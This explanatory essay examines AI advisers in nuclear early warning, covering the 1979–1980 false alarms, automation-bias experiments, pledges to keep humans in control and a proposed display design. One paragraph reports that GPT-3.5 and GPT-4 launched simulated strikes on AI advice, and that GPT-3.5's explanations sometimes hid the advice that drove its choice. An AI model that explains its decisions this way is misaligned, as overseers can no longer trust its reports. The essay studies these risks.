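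According to published accounts, NORAD's commander then reports how confident the command is that an attack is under way, using words such as "medium" or "high". These words can mislead, just as "serious possibility" did in 1951. If the commander uses "high" for anything above 90% and the president takes it to mean 99.9%, the president may underestimate the risk of a mistaken strike by a factor of 100.

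A missile takes between 8 and 35 minutes to reach its target, depending on its trajectory. The table gives approximate times for a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the exhaust |
| 1–5 | NORAD makes a first assessment, and the satellites lose the missile when its engines burn out |
| 10–15 | Ground-based radar detects the missile |
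| 15–25 | The president decides, and any order goes out |
| 30 | The warhead arrives |

The first evidence that doesn't come from satellites arrives only after a third to a half of the missile's flight. The United States keeps the option of launching its own land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) says this may leave less than 20 minutes to decide. The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted by Sankaran, wrote that the decision-maker is left "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

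### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighter planes took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and concluded after about six minutes that the alarm was false. The screens had been showing a training scenario that had got into the live warning computer.

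Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors had detected nothing. The false alarm recurred three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to other command posts. The equipment constantly tested the connection by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

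Dual phenomenology could not prevent either alarm, because both errors occurred after the data had left the sensors. A single training file can contain simulated data from both satellites and radars. If both kinds of data reach the screen through the same computer, their agreement is much weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. An AI adviser that took its data from that computer in 1979 could have reported a probability close to 100%, even if it was well calibrated on real sensor readings.

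Officers found that both alarms were false by checking the source, so a display should help them do this quickly. It should show which sensor each report came from and whether the staff at that site have confirmed it. The 1980 alarms were also inconsistent in a way a real attack wouldn't be, with the reported number of missiles jumping from two to hundreds and then falling to zero. Someone who saw only "attack" or "95%" would have missed that clue.

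A Senate investigation counted 147 false alarms between January 1979 and June 1980, about two a week, that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, 147 false alarms in a row can't rule out that as many as 2% of such alarms would be real.

### A simulated crisis with a mistaken AI

In 1979 and 1980, officers believed their sensors rather than the false warnings on their screens. An experiment for an undergraduate thesis tested whether people would do the same when the false warning came from an AI they had come to trust.

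The 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

One group had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, although the researcher had written it for the experiment. The AI was reliable in all four practice crises for one of these groups, but for the other it once reported an absurdly high risk in a crisis that was plainly not dangerous. In the fifth crisis, the indicators again suggested little danger, but the AI reported a 67% chance of attack and recommended a preemptive strike.

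| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The AI's assessment was supposed to rest on the same 25 indicators that participants had, so it had no information they lacked. Following it anyway is *automation bias*, accepting a machine's advice against other evidence one could have weighed. People who had seen only a reliable AI also raised their own estimates of the danger.

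Participants saw the AI's probability and its recommendation to strike together, so the experiment can't show which one led people to launch. The probability alone may have been enough. Across all five crises, people tended to launch once they thought an attack was about 61% likely, and anyone who believed the AI's figure of 67% was already past that point.

A threshold of 61% is alarmingly low, because by the action-threshold formula it implies that starting a nuclear war by mistake is only about 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike first. Even a perfectly calibrated probability of 67% would have been far below the 99.9% threshold used in earlier examples. A leader who is shown an accurate probability but no threshold could therefore still order a disastrous strike.

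The result comes from a small sample. The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable AI, 3 among 34 without an AI, and 4 among 44 with the AI that had failed. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise. The study tested only one crisis, and answering a survey is very different from being on duty at NORAD. No group received the same warning from a human adviser, a limitation noted in the thesis. People might have trusted a human expert just as readily, in which case the problem would not be specific to machines.

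Participants seemed to lose the bias after seeing the AI fail once, which suggests that showing people a failure could be an easy way to train them. But the fifth crisis tested only a false warning, so participants may have learned either to examine the AI's warnings critically or to ignore them. To find out which, researchers would need to add a crisis in which the AI is right and the danger is hard to see in the indicators.

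The thesis also reports the same experiment on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs in each condition. Without the AI's advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation described the indicators as dangerous and didn't mention the advice. Newer models may do better, but a second AI that can read the first one's conclusion is not an independent check, and its explanation may not show where its opinion came from.

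### Would trained officers defer to an AI?

Real officers may be more careful than survey participants because much more is at stake. But they would also be under greater stress and might have worked with a reliable system for years, whereas the participants had seen it in just four crises. Overall, officers could be either more or less careful than the participants.

In 2024 the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment on automation bias in national security. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to follow it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on a new warning system might therefore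 lead officers to trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. These participants were members of the public too, and their task did not involve detecting a nuclear attack.

Professionals have followed military systems that were wrong. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even with human operators involved. Those operators had very little time to decide, as nuclear officers would.

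Too little trust also causes problems. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, players acting as leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations. That is sensible if there are hours to spare, but a leader with six minutes can't audit a model, so somebody has to do most of the examining before the alert.

### Restraint, filtering or no AI

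Sankaran argues that the most valuable AI would make the case that an alarm is false. Existing systems already process data quickly, so more speed would add little. Leaders need help resisting a warning that is frightening and seems certain. In 1983, restraint depended on Petrov's judgment and, that November, on that of the American general Leonard Perroots, who advised against raising readiness when Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. A later review for the president called Perroots' decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Sankaran proposes training an AI on past false alarms so that leaders don't have to rely on luck to hear the case against an alarm.

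The NATO survey supports part of this idea, since officials overestimated whichever possibility they were asked about. But an AI that argues for restraint during every alert provides no evidence about whether an attack is real, because it would argue the same way in either case. It has to be able to report that it looked for an innocent explanation and found none. It would also have few past false alarms to learn from, and an enemy who knew about the AI could try to make an attack resemble a past false alarm.

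A more limited proposal is to let AI process sensor data and leave the interpretation to people. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives several examples. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. These uses are attractive because engineers can test them. Countries launch test missiles and space rockets regularly, and equipment fails often enough to leave a record.

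However, if a filter discards a real missile as a false track, nobody further up the chain can question that decision. If the same program processes both the satellite and the radar data, its errors can affect both, which would undo much of the benefit of having two kinds of sensor. Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, and keeping a warning system that works without AI. Both precautions would help, although algorithms trained on different data can still make the same mistakes.

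The first argument for keeping AI out of warning altogether is the lack of data on nuclear crises. Messmer adds that these crises depend heavily on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved, and that people often can't tell how a neural network reached its conclusion. If the network is wrong, officers may not have the time or information to challenge it. Messmer recommends a temporary moratorium on using such opaque models in nuclear decision support.

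A ban would not remove machine error, though. Conventional computers produced the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and an AI that spotted a broken chip or a misleading reflection could have shortened them. Messmer herself thinks AI in early warning could reduce risk if it gives leaders more time. But Higgins warns that countries may instead use faster analysis to respond faster.

The objections to AI are strongest for programs that estimate an enemy's intentions or recommend a strike, since nobody can test those against real nuclear attacks. They are weaker for programs that check sensors and look for innocent explanations. Limiting AI to these tasks would keep most of what Sankaran and Agahi want, as long as the screen shows the results as evidence and the original data stays available.

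Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments, but much of the system is classified, so they inferred a good deal from public documents.

### What governments have promised

According to Higgins, the United States, Britain, France and China have promised that humans will control the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch them. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, called AI "central" to modernizing nuclear command systems but said human judgment would remain the final authority.

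President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general and doesn't mention weapons. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will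 work.

These promises usefully rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they don't cover what the human should be shown. A president who sees the word "attack" in red beside a recommended strike, and approves it within a minute, would satisfy Bessent's wording. Every launch in the simulated crises would too, because a person made each decision.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the report was false and that staff had used AI to produce it. According to Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, the military had already planned to intercept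 the ship, and officials found the error only shortly before the operation. For Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the episode illustrates the limits of relying on a "human in the loop". People did stop the operation, but they had much more time to find the error than they would have with a missile in flight.

Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how its systems could fail once they include AI. A useful safeguard would be a minimum standard for displays. For example, it could bar any screen from recommending a nuclear strike, or require every warning to show which of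 its sources are independent.

### An example of a display

Suppose two satellites report missiles rising from an enemy's launch sites. Four minutes after launch, an adviser built on the principles above might show the following. All the numbers are invented, and most come from earlier examples.

| Line | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1% to 33% |
| Before the alert | 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000 if the crisis has raised the risk |
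| Satellite A | Reports a launch: odds × 990 |
| Satellite B | Reports the same launch: odds × 1 to 10, because sunlight could fool both |
| Radar | Too early to see missiles: no evidence either way |
| Source check | Both satellite ground stations confirm these reports |
| Do now | Check other sensors, put crews on alert |
| Not justified | Dispersing aircraft (needs 50%), strike (needs 99.9%) |
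| In 8 minutes | If radar detects missiles: 91% to 99.8%. If not: 0.01% to 0.5% |

The low end of the range is the probability if the base rate is normal and Satellite B repeats all of Satellite A's false alarms, so that B's report adds no evidence. The high end is the probability if a crisis has made an attack five times as likely and B repeats only one in ten of A's false alarms. The odds are then 1/19,999 × 990 × 9.9, or about 0.49, which is a probability of 33%.

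If the adviser treated the two satellites as fully independent, it would show 91% to 98% and advise dispersing aircraft. The advice therefore depends heavily on the figure for shared errors, which is the hardest one to check. Engineers could support the claim that B repeats at most one in ten of A's false alarms if B had repeated none of about 30 such alarms. With three watches a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per watch, collecting 30 would take about 27 years, so the range on the screen has to include the possibility that B adds nothing.

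Officials can act on a range as wide as 1% to 33% if every value in it leads to the same actions. Here, the whole range is above the threshold for alerting crews and below the threshold for dispersing aircraft. Officials need a more exact number only if the range crosses a threshold, and the display could show when it does.

The "source check" line is based on the alarms of 1979 and 1980. If a ground station denies sending a report, the screen should show the denial prominently, and the AI should stop counting the report as evidence. A similar line could list innocent explanations the AI has examined, such as the angle of the sun. This would give leaders much of what Sankaran wants.

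The advice on the screen comes from thresholds that officials approved beforehand, not from the AI's own opinion. Those thresholds stay visible next to the advice.

One objection is that this display would hardly ever support a strike. A government that considers a mistaken strike 1,000 times as bad as failing to strike would need a probability above 99.9%, and radar confirmation raises it to at most 99.8%. A third kind of independent evidence could raise it enough, but the clearest such evidence might be the first nuclear explosions, so that government has in effect decided to wait for them. A government that put the ratio at 9 to 1 could strike at 90%, as soon as radar confirmed the satellites' reports. The display can't show which ratio is right, but governments can use it to see the consequences of each long before an alert.

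### When there is less time

The screen has roughly 100 words, which take about half a minute to read in calm conditions. There is time for that if the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in eight, with perhaps four left by the time NORAD had made its assessment. Duty officers would still need the full display, but the president could get one line: "1% to 33%. Alert crews. Strike not justified. Radar result in two minutes."

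A short deadline doesn't make an attack more likely. It can make waiting more harmful, for instance if a country would lose its land-based missiles, but officials can account for that when they set the threshold in advance. With a probability of 33%, striking would make sense only if failing to strike were at least twice as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. A president who feels rushed may not make that comparison, so the screen should show the threshold next to the probability until the alert ends.

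Stating in advance what the radar could reveal may also reduce the pressure. It gives leaders a specific reason to wait and prepares them for a sudden jump from 33% to 99.8%, which might otherwise feel like proof. But the radar result could arrive late or not at all. The adviser would then have to say whether the radar had scanned and detected nothing or had failed to return a result, because only a scan that detects nothing is evidence against an attack.

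None of this has been tested under pressure. Researchers could rerun the simulated crises with trained officers, showing one group only the AI's 67% estimate, a second group the estimate with a recommendation to strike, and a third the estimate with the threshold and when the next evidence will arrive. Some of the simulated attacks would have to be real within the exercise, because otherwise a display could succeed just by making everyone do nothing.
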